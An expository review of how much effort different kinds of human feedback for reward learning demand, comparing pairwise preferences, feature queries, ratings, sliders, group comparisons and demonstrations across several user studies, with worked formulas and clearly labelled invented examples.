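# Asking people which features matter: the burden compared with pairwise preference queries

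## Comparison queries, feature queries and how burden is measured

Preference-based reward learning is a branch of machine learning where a program uses a person's answers to questions to estimate what that person wants, instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote down. Researchers use it to train robots and, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train language models. The usual question is a comparison query, in which the person sees two examples and picks the better one. Developers favour comparison queries partly because they think people find them easy to answer. But each answer gives little information, so some researchers add feature queries, which are questions about measurable aspects of the examples, such as a car's speed. Only experiments can show whether the extra questions take more of people's time and patience than they save, and the relevant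 ones are mostly small.

Suppose a person watches two short clips of a self-driving car behind slower traffic. In clip A the car drives fast and follows closely. In clip B it drives more slowly and leaves a wide gap. Both cars keep equally well to the centre of the lane. The person picks B. Perhaps they dislike speed, or perhaps they care only about the gap. They may even like speed but dislike tailgating more. The choice would be the same in all three cases, so it doesn't reveal the reason behind it. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with mushrooms. A forager's choice between two mushrooms shows which one they find tastier, but not that green mushrooms are the zesty ones.

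### The reward model behind a comparison

A learner needs some account of how wants produce answers. Most of the studies here assume a reward model that is a weighted sum of features:

R(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

Each f measures one feature of example x, and each weight w is how much the person cares about that feature. Here are invented numbers for the two clips, coded so that a higher feature value is better for this person.

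| Feature | Weight | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gap to other cars | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Lane centring | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Clip A scores 0.45 + 0.30 + 0.24 = 0.99, and clip B scores 0.25 + 0.80 + 0.24 = 1.29. Adding the terms assumes that people value each feature separately, which is not always true. In an example from Peng and colleagues, someone may prefer a football to a basketball without separately liking the football's size, colour or bounce.

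People also make mistakes, and the Bradley-Terry model allows for them. It gives the chance that a person picks A over B as

P(A) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

where β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person tosses a coin, and as β grows they pick the higher-scoring clip ever more reliably. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, fitted β to the answers of a few pilot users in a driving task, and got 1.6 for comparisons asked alone and 5.65 for comparisons that came with a feature query. With the invented rewards above, β = 1.6 gives a 62% chance that the person picks B, and β = 5.65 gives 84%. (The borrowed values only illustrate the formula. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities as they were, so a coefficient has no meaning apart from the units of its own reward.)

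Clip B has 0.5 more gap and 0.4 less speed, so the learner can infer from one button press only that 0.5 times the weight on gap probably exceeds 0.4 times the weight on speed. Many pairs of weights satisfy that inequality. The clips did not differ in lane centring, so the answer gives no information about its weight.

### Four kinds of feature query

Researchers use "feature query" for several rather different questions. The same person, watching the same two clips, would answer each of them differently.

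**Which features matter?** The person goes through a list of features and ticks the ones they care about. The driver in the example would tick all three, including lane centring, because the question is about what they want in general, not just in this pair.

**Which feature explains the choice?** Basu and colleagues ask people to name the one feature that did most to make them prefer one drive to the other. The driver in the example should name the gap. Lane centring drops out however much they value it, since the clips do not differ there. The matching formula makes the chance of naming feature i proportional to

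exp(β × wᵢ × |fᵢ(A) − fᵢ(B)|)

so a feature comes up often when it is important and also differs a lot. The pilot users' fitted β for this kind of question was 3.8, which here gives a 68% chance of "gap", 22% of "speed" and 10% of "lane centring". The 22% looks too generous, because speed counted in favour of the clip that the person rejected. Basu and colleagues mention a stricter version that would admit only features pointing the same way as the choice, but they did not adopt it.

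**Which example is better on each feature?** The person gives one feature preference per feature, such as A on speed, B on gap and neither on lane centring. Peng and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry formula to each answer, using the reward from that feature alone instead of the total. With their six mushroom features, a pair takes seven answers instead of one. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) uses a similar query, in which people say which of two states has a named feature "better respected", or that the states are equivalent. People are judging the feature rather than saying which state they like, so a driver could say that clip B respects the gap better and still prefer clip A.

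A query can also ask the driver to explain the choice in their own words, such as "B leaves more room". A program then turns the sentence into a list of features, and a learner may add pragmatic inference, treating whatever the person left out as irrelevant to the choice. Peng and colleagues use this assumption to create more training data. They swap the unmentioned features between the two examples, keep the answer, and train on the new pair as well. With k unmentioned features that differ, one answer yields up to 2ᵏ − 1 extra pairs. The risk is that the driver cares about speed but didn't mention it. After the swap, the fast car and the slow car have each been preferred once, so the learner's weight on speed will drift towards zero.

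### How much an answer can carry

A question with n possible answers can carry at most log₂(n) bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), Koppol, Admoni and Simmons counted the possible answers for the common types of query. A preference between two options has two possible answers, so it carries at most 1 bit, and a ranking of N options has N × (N − 1) × … × 1. Naming one feature out of seven, the number in the driving study, carries at most log₂(7), or about 2.8 bits. The comparison and the named feature together have 14 possible answers and carry at most about 3.8 bits, while six separate feature preferences carry at most 6 bits.

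Adding a third answer, "about equal", raises the most information a comparison can give from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. It may also make answering easier. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), users found such comparisons slightly but consistently easier than marking their preference on a sliding scale.

Real answers give much less information than these ceilings, mostly because people are noisy. Suppose a learner considers two kinds of driver equally likely: the one above, who picks B 84% of the time, and a mirror image who picks A 84% of the time. One answer gives about 0.38 bits about which kind the driver is. If each kind picks their favourite only 62% of the time, the answer gives 0.04 bits, roughly a ninth as much, although the ceiling is 1 bit in both cases. Feature queries fall just as far short. With three equally likely kinds of driver, each with a different favourite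 feature and the 68/22/10 split above, the ceiling is 1.58 bits but an answer gives about 0.39. On these numbers, the reliable comparison and the feature query give nearly the same amount of information, and the difference between a reliable and a noisy comparison is far larger than the difference between query types.

Three things besides noise can limit how much useful information an answer gives. An answer the learner could already guess adds little, so many systems use active query selection, which chooses each next pair by how much its answer should teach. A comparison and the reason for it also overlap, so the second answer is partly predictable from the first. Finally, some information makes no difference to behaviour, because two sets of weights may lead to the same way of driving.

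### Measuring what the answers cost

Burden in these studies means the time, effort and frustration of answering. Time is the easiest to record, though the measurement depends on when timing starts. Koppol and colleagues timed each answer from when the material appeared until the person submitted it, so their figures include time spent watching as well as deciding.

Measuring effort and frustration requires self-reports, usually Likert items, which are statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The mushroom study used four such items on a scale of 1 to 7, among them "I was frustrated with providing labels". These items are easy to administer, but each gives only one number per person, and that number depends on the wording.

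Koppol and colleagues added a behavioural check. While answering, people also had to press a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink, on the assumption that higher mental load slows reactions. The check and the self-reports disagreed. In an image-captioning task, people rated marking the part of an image that justified a caption as the most effortful of four activities, but they reacted to the circle fastest while doing it. This activity also took the longest, which may have given them more time to watch the circle.

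The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is the standard questionnaire. Sandra Hart at the agency's Ames Research Center developed it in the 1980s, by NASA's account, and its first users studied pilots. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The frustration item, as HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) reproduces it, reads "How insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed versus secure, gratified, content, relaxed and complacent" the person felt. The NASA manual prescribes two steps. People rate each scale from 0 to 100, and they also go through all 15 pairs of scales, choosing in each pair the one that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they chose it, from 0 to 5, and the overall score is

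workload = (sum of weight × rating over the six scales) / 15

Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, a shortcut known as Raw TLX. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) reviewed 29 studies that compared raw and weighted scores. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. But the two scores are not interchangeable. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025), the same ratings gave a raw average of 52 and a weighted average of 65.

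The weighting step is itself a feature query, since people choose which aspects of a task made it hard. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo had people use the TLX to rate the work of filling in the TLX. The version with 15 successive pairs took a median of 156 seconds, against 81 for the ratings alone, and median frustration was 70 against 40. Time pressure hardly differed, and the researchers suspect that the long run of pairwise choices caused the extra frustration. With seven people in one group and ten in the other, this is weak evidence at best, but it suggests that two-way choices can become tiresome when there are many of them.

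According to the HRI Scale Database, the original documentation of the TLX meets 5 of 13 good practices in scale development (38%) and does not report a measure of reliability. A more worrying result comes from *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), in which 98 people did a single-key text-entry task at a slow speed or at double that speed. The fast version was much harder by an objective measure, taking about twice as many scanning steps per character (11.8 against 5.6). Yet the average raw TLX scores were 48 for the fast version and 52 for the slow one, with no significant difference. A finding of "no significant difference in workload" is therefore weak evidence that two interfaces are equally burdensome.

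A single workload rating given after a task is also ambiguous about duration. Babaei and colleagues distinguish peak, average and accumulated workload, and nobody knows how much each contributes to the rating. Twenty mildly tiring minutes and five intense ones could get the same score. Researchers have not agreed on the point at which workload becomes too high, and Hart thought the field was a long way from doing so.

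### Measuring the quality of the answers

Low burden is of little use if the answers are poor. The cleanest way to test label quality is to give participants a known reward. In the mushroom study, people learned to read a scoring rule and then answered according to it, so every question had a correct answer. This measures how well people apply someone else's preferences, which may be easier or harder than consulting their own.

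Real preferences can't be checked against known correct answers. Researchers can ask the same question twice and count how often a person gives the same answer, or count how often different people agree, although two people who disagree may both be right about what they want. They can also judge the trained model. In simulations, where the true weights are known, Basu and colleagues computed several measures, including regret, which is the true reward lost by driving according to the learned weights. For real drivers, they built one reward model from each query type and had every person choose between the resulting drives in ten new situations. This kind of test doesn't separate improvement due to more accurate answers from improvement due to having more answers to learn from.

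### Who answers which queries

The driving study was within-subjects, meaning the same 10 people used both interfaces. The mushroom study was between-subjects, meaning each group used only one of the three query types, with 12 people in each group.

Whether the same people or separate groups rate each query type matters a good deal for frustration ratings, because one person's 3 is another person's 5. Koppol and colleagues had each participant try four types of interaction but split the participants between two task domains, and they declined to compare Likert ratings across the domains for that reason. Separate groups can still work if they are large enough for personal habits to average out. With 12 people per group, the usual power calculation shows that a study can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more.

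In within-subjects designs, the first interface can affect how people experience the second. Hart warns that a very different task just beforehand can shift TLX ratings. The standard remedy is to vary the order, and Koppol and colleagues used every possible ordering of their four types. The effect may be small in practice. In the text-entry experiment, the average score was 49.9 after an easy memory task and 50.6 after a hard one.

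### Adding up the total

Cost per query is the number that studies most often report, and it can mislead. The comparison that matters is

total burden = cost of learning the interface + number of queries × cost per query

where the number of queries is however many it takes to reach a model of a given quality. The following figures are invented. A feature query adds six seconds to each comparison and needs a longer introduction, but the learner gets by with fewer pairs.

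| Invented figures | Comparison only | Comparison plus feature query |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the interface | 60 s | 180 s |
| Time per query | 10 s | 16 s |
| Demanding task: queries needed | 60 | 25 |
| Demanding task: total time | 660 s | 580 s |
| Simple task: queries needed | 15 | 8 |
| Simple task: total time | 210 s | 308 s |

The slower query takes less total time on the demanding task but more on the simple one. It nearly halves the number of queries on the simple task, but the time this saves is less than the two extra minutes of instruction. Excluding the time spent learning, a query that takes 1.6 times as long saves time overall only if it cuts the number of queries by more than 37.5%.

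The sum works well for seconds but less well for frustration, which may build up over a session instead of rising by the same amount with every query. It also requires knowing how many queries the richer type saves, which few experiments report directly. The driving study gave people 20 queries of each type and the mushroom study gave everyone 30, so both fixed the number of queries and compared the models at the end. The saving can be estimated from the learning curves by finding how many richer queries it took to reach the quality that plain comparisons reached at the last question.

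## What comparisons, ratings and demonstrations cost people

Picking the better of two clips is surely less work than writing a reward function by hand, but it may be more work than giving one clip a thumbs-up or even doing the task oneself. In a 2021 study of 144 crowd workers by Koppol and colleagues, pairwise comparisons were somewhat harder than giving a thumbs-up and clearly easier than marking the good part of a clip.

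### Four ways of teaching a machine

Their framework describes an interaction by how much the person sees, how much they give back, at how many points they can choose to step in, and how many different answers they could give. Under this framework, the common ways of teaching a machine fall into four families. The experiment used one simple method from each family, both in a game where a small spacecraft must land upright between two flags and in a photograph captioning task. In the game, the four methods looked like this for a flight of T steps.

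| Family | What the person does | What they see first | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Flies the lander with four controls | No example | 4ᵀ |
| Categorizing | Gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | One flight | 2 |
| Sorting | Picks the better flight | Two flights | 2 |
| Evaluating | Marks the best stretch of a flight | One flight | T(T + 1)/2 |

For a flight of 100 steps, a demonstration could carry at most 200 bits of information, a marked stretch about 12 bits and each of the other types of answer 1 bit. Koppol and colleagues trained no model on the answers, so nobody knows how much of this information a learner would have received. They measured only how the queries affected people, and they expected effort to grow with the number of possible answers.

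Each participant answered five questions of each type in one of the two tasks. These are the significant differences.

| Measure | Lander game | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Rated mental effort | Marking highest; comparing above thumbs | Marking highest |
| Time per answer | Marking slowest; comparing slower than thumbs or demonstrating | Marking slowest |
| Confidence in the answer | Demonstrating and thumbs above comparing and marking | Demonstrating highest, then thumbs |
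| Frustration | Marking highest | Marking highest |
| Order of preference | Demonstrating, comparing, thumbs, marking | Thumbs, comparing, demonstrating, marking |

(For the effort ratings in the game, the paper prints a test statistic of about 10⁻¹³, which would mean no difference at all. It is presumably a p-value in the wrong place, since the follow-up tests found clear differences.)

Much of the time a comparison takes seems to be spent watching the options. In the game, people had to watch a second video to compare two options, and comparisons took longer than thumbs-up ratings. In the captioning task, they only had to read one more word beside the same photograph, and the difference in time was not significant. Frustration did not differ detectably between comparing, rating and demonstrating in either task.

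People found demonstrations among the easiest kinds of feedback to give, even though demonstrations allow by far the most possible answers. This is perhaps because people steering a lander don't think through every possible flight. The lander's four keys are also simple to operate, whereas a robot arm with many joints would be harder to control. The lander players ranked comparisons above thumbs-up ratings, although comparisons took them more time and effort.

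### Rating one clip instead of comparing two

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared ratings with pairwise preferences and also trained agents on the answers. To give a rating, a person watches one short clip and puts it in a class, such as "bad" or "good". The reward model predicts a total reward for each clip and rescales the totals so that the worst clip so far scores 0 and the best scores 1. The program then sets the boundaries between classes so that each class contains the same share of clips as the person put in it. If the person has called 60% of the clips bad, 60% of the predicted scores fall below the boundary between "bad" and "good".

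With two classes, their formula for the chance that a person calls a clip good simplifies to

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(s − b)))

where s is the clip's rescaled score, b is the boundary and k plays the part of the rationality coefficient. At k = 30 and b = 0.6, a clip that scores 0.7 has a 95% chance of the label "good", and one that scores 0.62 has a 65% chance. This is the Bradley-Terry curve with a fixed standard in place of the second clip. A rating is in effect a comparison with a standard in the person's head, which saves watching another clip but goes wrong if the standard moves. White and colleagues name inconsistent ratings, as people tire or lose attention, as an open problem. Earlier research cited by Koppol and colleagues had already found that people reward too generously and that their ratings shift over time.

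Twenty people who did not know the simulated robots took part. Seven taught a cheetah-like robot to run, seven taught a swimmer to swim, and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. Everyone used each method for 30 minutes, in random order, with a ten-minute break in between. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and the ratings had only two classes.

People gave about 14 ratings a minute (one every 4.3 seconds) and 8.7 comparisons a minute (one every 6.9 seconds). Over half an hour, that is roughly 420 ratings or 260 comparisons. If people watched the two clips in a pair one after the other, the second clip accounts for one to two of the extra 2.6 seconds, and they probably spent the rest deciding. On the cheetah task, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. The researchers think this was mainly because the clips in a pair looked so similar.

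After each half hour, people answered questions worded as in the NASA-TLX about demand, success, effort and frustration, and at the end they chose between the methods on the same points. Ratings did better on both questionnaires. People found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging, and they felt they had done the task better with ratings. But they showed no overall preference when asked which method they liked more, and one person liked comparisons because they were more challenging. White and colleagues plot medians and quartiles without significance tests, so the direction of these results is easier to trust than their size.

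The two methods differed less in the agents they trained than in the questionnaire answers. For the same amount of human time, ratings did about as well as comparisons on the cheetah task and as well or better on the swimmer, though one person's ratings produced a cheetah that failed completely. Ratings did better on both tasks when the researchers kept only the best three of the seven participants, but this is weak evidence because they chose those three after seeing the scores. Both methods taught the hopper a backflip. People gave 60% more ratings than comparisons and the agents were of roughly equal quality, so a single rating may have taught the learner less than a single comparison did.

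The study may also underestimate how well ratings can work, because its 20 participants had only two classes to choose from. When one of the researchers rated cheetah clips using two to eight classes, with three runs for each number of classes, the agents learned better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. With more classes, each rating would carry more information but would presumably take longer to choose.

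### Easy pairs and hard pairs

The slow cheetah comparisons suggest that the burden depends on which pairs the program shows. *Asking Easy Questions*, a 2019 paper by Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, addresses this in how it selects queries. In its example, a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres a second is equally likely to be right, a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the possibilities in half. But nobody can see the difference between those speeds, so the answer will be close to a coin toss.

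Their criterion is information gain, and it works as follows.

1. The program keeps a collection of possible feature weights, each a guess at what the person wants.
2. For a candidate pair, it predicts how likely a person with each set of weights would be to pick each clip.
3. It averages those predictions and computes how uncertain it is about the answer.
4. It also computes how uncertain each of those imagined people would be about their own answer, and averages the results.
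5. It subtracts the second uncertainty from the first, shows the pair with the largest difference, updates its guesses and starts again.

In symbols,

gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w)

where w is a set of weights and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a two-way choice with probabilities p and 1 − p, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Suppose that the learner considers two kinds of driver equally likely and has three invented pairs to choose from.

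| Pair | First kind picks B | Second kind picks B | Learner's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical drives | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A crash (A) and a safe drive (B) | 98% | 98% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| A fast drive (A) and a roomy one (B) | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The question about the crash is easy for a person to answer, but the learner could already predict the response. With the identical drives, the learner can't predict the answer only because the person is unsure. Only the last pair is worth asking about, because each kind of driver would answer confidently and their answers would differ.

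Volume removal, the rival criterion at the time, scores a pair by how much of the range of possible weights the answer is expected to rule out. It doesn't account for the person's uncertainty, so the nearly identical drives and the last pair both score 0.5. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same clip twice is an optimal choice under volume removal. The method works in practice because the computer's search usually settles on some other pair.

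Fifteen people compared clips from two simulations, a driving task and a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 people compared movements of a real robot. For each task, everyone answered 30 questions in shuffled order, 15 chosen by information gain and 15 by the other criterion, without knowing which was which. After each question, they rated how easy the choice had been on a scale of 1 to 7. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In both simulations, people also saw significantly fewer information-gain pairs that they could not tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour the program learned from those pairs (p < 0.05).

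The formula counts a pair as easy if the person should be confident of the answer. It does not account for how long the clips are or how closely the person has to watch them, and it relies on the model of human choice being roughly right.

Bıyık and colleagues added a rule for when to stop. The program subtracts a cost from each question's expected gain and stops when the result is negative for every remaining question. Under their model, the expected gain from a question never grows as the program learns more, so there is no reason to continue in the hope of a better question later. Setting the cost is difficult because someone has to decide how many bits a few seconds of a person's time are worth. They tested the rule only on simulated users.

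### Saying how much better

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) replaced the two buttons with a slider, so that people could also show how strongly they preferred one clip over the other. Their model assumes that the slider's position is proportional to the difference in reward between the clips, until the difference is large enough that the person pushes the slider all the way.

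In the invented driving example, clip B scores 0.30 more than clip A. If a person pushes the slider to the end for any difference of 0.75 or more, they will move it 0.30/0.75 = 0.4 of the way towards B. The slider shows how much higher B scores relative to that person's cut-off, whereas a plain choice would show only that B scores higher. The program has to estimate the cut-off along with the weights.

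In simulated driving with 20 queries, sliders raised the match between the learned and true weights from 0.77 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Wilde and colleagues then ran two online studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot served drinks. People answered ten questions with a slider and ten by making a choice that included an "about equal" button. In both studies, the models trained on slider answers predicted ten further answers better (p < 0.001). Those ten were also given with a slider, which could favour the models trained on sliders, but the researchers ran the test on a mixed set as well.

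People rated the slider a little less easy than the choice (p < 0.01). They did not rate it significantly more expressive or like the resulting robot behaviour significantly more. Sliders scored a little lower than choices when the program picked pairs at random and a little higher when it picked them by information gain. In this task, the extra effort gave a better statistical model but no benefit that people could notice. The researchers suspect that a harder task would have shown one.

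Noise probably explains part of the disappointing result. The sliders had 21 positions, so an answer could carry up to 4.4 bits, compared with 1.58 for the three-way choice. But pilot users were so imprecise that the researchers set the typical error at 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is three or four positions. With that much noise, and true preferences spread evenly along the scale, a slider answer carries only about 0.9 bits about the true position, compared with about 0.7 for a three-way choice by someone equally imprecise.

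### Comparing whole groups

Another approach gets several labels from one decision. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that arranges clips of a robot in a circular chart, with similar behaviours next to one another. The person selects two groups, removes or swaps any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. The program then pairs clips across the groups until each clip has appeared at least once, so one decision about a group of five clips and a group of eight yields eight labelled pairs.

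Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning taught a simulated hopper to move to the right. They gave feedback with this group tool and with ordinary pairwise comparisons for 21 minutes each, in varying order. The group tool produced 86.7% more labelled pairs on average, and 10.8% of its labels were wrong by the task's true reward, against 12.8% with pairwise comparisons. However, pairs from the same decision are not independent, since one bad decision can produce several wrong labels.

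The hoppers trained with the group tool earned a mean reward of 1043, against 648 for pairwise comparisons, and did better in seven of the ten sessions. Kompatscher and colleagues say the sample is too small to claim significance. If the tools were equally good, the group tool would still do better in seven or more of ten sessions about 17% of the time. One session, with a reward above 2500, also raised the group tool's mean a great deal. The mean for the other nine is below 881, which is still higher than the pairwise mean but much closer to it.

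The experts rated the group tool more efficient and useful, and the pairwise tool easier to use. Even the person who trained the best hopper found pairwise comparisons "less cognitively demanding". The group tool also takes some learning. Each participant had a 30-minute introduction to the two tools, longer than either block of feedback, and one said the group tool still took several rounds to get used to.

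The paper's headline figure, a 69% improvement in reward, comes from a simulation with an idealised user who picks groups by their true average rewards. In another simulation, every method had to learn from the same number of labelled pairs. Groups chosen by the program did worse than pairwise comparisons, while groups chosen by the simulated user did somewhat better, though not significantly (p = 0.08). Grouping by itself therefore did not make a label more useful. The gains came from having more labels and perhaps from letting the user choose what to compare.

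### Demonstrating and correcting

Koppol and colleagues place corrections in the same family as marking the best part of a clip, which people found the most burdensome of the four activities. But they didn't test corrections, and Islam, Das and colleagues (2023) got a result in the other direction in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*. Participants used five drones to defend a simulated airport against an intruder. In one condition, they gave full demonstrations, steering the drones by placing points on a map. In the other, a trained program flew the drones and participants stepped in to correct it.

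On the NASA-TLX, answered with 21-point sliders, participants reported lower mental demand, less time pressure and less effort when correcting the program than when controlling all five drones. This is broadly consistent with the lander result, where demonstrating was easy, because five drones are much harder to keep track of than one lander. The burden of a demonstration depends on how hard the task is for a person, while a correction lets the person skip the parts that the program already does well.

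Corrected flights took people less effort than full demonstrations and were also better training data. Eleven people supplied 500 demonstrations of each kind, and the researchers kept only those in which the intruder was stopped. In the harder version of the task, a new program that learned from the corrected flights won more than 80% of its games after 1,000 practice rounds, while a program without demonstrations needed 3,500 or more. Full demonstrations helped significantly less than corrected flights.

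Part of this advantage comes from the trained program, which did much of the flying in the corrected demonstrations. The program can't explain all of it, because 500 flights by a trained program alone also helped less than the corrected ones. But corrections require a fairly competent program to begin with, and the workload scores leave out the effort of producing it. The study also didn't include comparisons, which Merker and colleagues (2026) have since tested against demonstrations given by moving a robot by hand.

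### What can be compared across the studies

| Study | People | What the design held equal | How it measured burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koppol and colleagues | 144 | 5 questions per type | Time, reaction speed, single ratings |
| White and colleagues | 20 | 30 minutes per method | Answers per minute, TLX-style questions |
| Bıyık and colleagues | 15 and 12 | 15 questions per criterion | Ease from 1 to 7 after each question |
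| Wilde and colleagues | 18 and 14 | 10 questions per condition | Ease from 1 to 5 at the end |
| Kompatscher and colleagues | 10 | 21 minutes per tool | Ease and efficiency from 1 to 5 |
| Islam and colleagues | 11 demonstrators | 500 demonstrations per type | NASA-TLX from 1 to 21 |

Two experiments with different people and different robots found that judging one clip is quicker and less demanding than judging two, so the direction of that difference is fairly certain. There is less support for ranking all the methods from easiest to hardest as a thumbs-up, a comparison, and then a slider or a group comparison, because each step in that order rests on a different kind of test. The method tested against the slider had an "about equal" button that the lander players did not have, and experts used the method tested against the group tool.

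Burden ratings cannot be pooled across studies, because a point on a seven-point scale filled in after every question has no fixed relation to a point on a five-point scale filled in at the end. Response times share a unit, but they depend on the material. The figure of 6.9 seconds per comparison comes from clips of one or two seconds, so it is a poor guide to how long people take to choose between two long pieces of text.

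White and colleagues and Kompatscher and colleagues both gave each method the same amount of time, so their agents' scores reflect how quickly people could answer, but not how long they took to learn the interface. Wilde and colleagues instead gave each method the same number of questions. If a slider takes much longer to set than a button takes to press, the slider could lose some or all of its advantage if each method were given half an hour.

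The participants were also a narrow group, which included crowd workers, computing students and reinforcement learning specialists. None of the studies focused on people with paralysis, for whom fatigue from repeated comparisons may matter more than a few seconds per answer. The sessions were short. White and colleagues collected at most half an hour of feedback per method, and Koppol and colleagues asked only five questions per type, so the studies give little idea of how any of these methods feels after several hours.

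## Early experiments: classifying documents and teaching a robot

With comparisons, ratings, sliders and demonstrations, the program must infer which features matter. Researchers building text classifiers were already asking people about features in 2006. Robotics researchers took up the idea a few years later, well before Basu and colleagues added a feature query to comparisons of driving clips in 2018.

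Both groups compared feature queries with labels on single examples, such as "this message is about baseball", not with choices between two examples. Their time ratios therefore don't apply to comparison queries. Someone choosing between two articles has to read both, so a question about one word would save even more time. But watching two clips of a second or two each may take less time than reading one article. Topic labels, unlike preferences, also have a right answer that is the same for every reader. The experiments still show how quickly and accurately people answer questions about features, and how they feel about answering them.

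### Marking words as well as labelling documents

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into topics. To train one, a person usually reads one document at a time and says whether it belongs to the topic. The program picks the next document by choosing the one it classifies with the least confidence. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) added questions about single words and short phrases. A word counts as relevant if its presence helps distinguish the topic from everything else.

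One of their topics was Hurricane Mitch, in a news collection that also covered Hurricane George. The word "storm" appears in 50% of the articles about Mitch and 75% of those about George, so it does little to distinguish them. "Mitch" appears in 42% of the articles about Mitch and in none of those about George. A person can pick out the name immediately, but a program that has seen only two labelled articles can't, because many words differ between them and it has no good reason to favour any one.

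The system works in rounds.

1. The person labels the document that the program is least sure about.
2. The program retrains, ranks words by how well they seem to separate the topic from the rest, and shows the ten best that the person has not yet marked.
3. The person marks the relevant ones, without saying whether they point towards the topic or away from it.
4. The program multiplies the count of each marked word by ten in every document, and retrains.

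Suppose there are only two labelled documents and two words. The on-topic document contains the first word once and the second word twice, and the off-topic document has those counts reversed. The program gives the words weights of equal size and opposite sign. If the person marks the first word, the program multiplies its counts by ten, to 10 and 20, and gives it ten times the weight of the second. Since both the count and the weight are ten times as large, one occurrence of the marked word now moves the score 100 times as far as one occurrence of the other. Unmarked words keep some influence, in case the person overlooked a useful one.

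Eight people took part in a test of whether humans can supply these marks. Six were graduate students, five of them in computer science, and two worked for an IT company. None had used these document collections before. On average, each person covered two or three of the five tasks. They first judged words one at a time as "relevant" or "not relevant/don't know", and then labelled 15 documents per task. The researchers had ranked the words by how informative they were, using the full set of labelled documents, and shuffled the top 20 with others ranked much lower.

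| Task | Seconds per word | Seconds per document | Share of top 20 words found | Share of marked words in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 2.83 | 12.60 | 70% | 42% |
| Cars or motorcycles | 3.56 | 19.84 | 81% | 54% |
| Company earnings | 2.97 | 13.00 | 66% | 53% |
| Middle East politics | 2.38 | 12.93 | 55% | 68% |
| Hurricane Mitch | 2.38 | 13.19 | 56% | 72% |
| Average | 2.82 | 14.31 | 65% | 58% |

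Judging a word took about a fifth as long as labelling a document. On average, people found 13 of the 20 most informative words and marked roughly nine others. A classifier trained on 50 labelled documents found only 38% of the same words. Labelling those documents would take a person 12 minutes at the measured speed. People agreed with one another fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

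Although judging words was five times quicker than judging documents, participants did not find it easier. On a five-point scale where 5 means very easy, they gave words an average of 3.8 and documents 4.2. The gap is small and, with only eight people, could be chance, but it is still a good reason not to infer effort from time. People who knew little about a topic found the words very hard to judge, and most participants felt that they knew little (2.4 out of 5 for expertise).

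Part of the difficulty probably came from seeing each word without context. One participant rejected "ct" in the earnings task and realised that it stood for "cents" only when she got to the documents. Such mistakes were more likely because participants always judged the words first. Raghavan and colleagues chose this order so that reading the documents could not improve the answers about words, and they expected people to do better in a system that mixes the two kinds of question.

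Another result from the earnings task supports asking people about words rather than documents. A participant without a background in finance often confused articles about earnings with articles about acquisitions, so her document labels were poor. Yet she identified 14 of the 20 informative words and wrongly picked five others. She could mark "shares" as informative without knowing which of the two topics it belonged to.

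To measure the effect on accuracy, the researchers replayed the participants' marks in a simulation. Whenever the program showed a word that a participant had marked earlier, the simulated participant marked it. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a classifier misses on-topic documents or includes off-topic ones.

| Task | 7 documents | 7 documents and word marks | 22 documents | 22 documents and word marks |
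|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

Word marks helped in every row, but these columns hold the number of documents equal, not the person's time. Someone who has labelled seven documents has also been shown up to 50 words. At the measured speeds, this takes about four minutes, more than half of it spent on the words. Labelling 22 documents and no words takes five and a quarter minutes, about 30% longer, and scores 0.03 to 0.11 higher than seven documents with word marks on four of the five tasks. On those four tasks, marking words was therefore probably about as useful per minute as labelling documents. On Hurricane Mitch it was far more useful, because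 22 labelled documents taught the program almost nothing.

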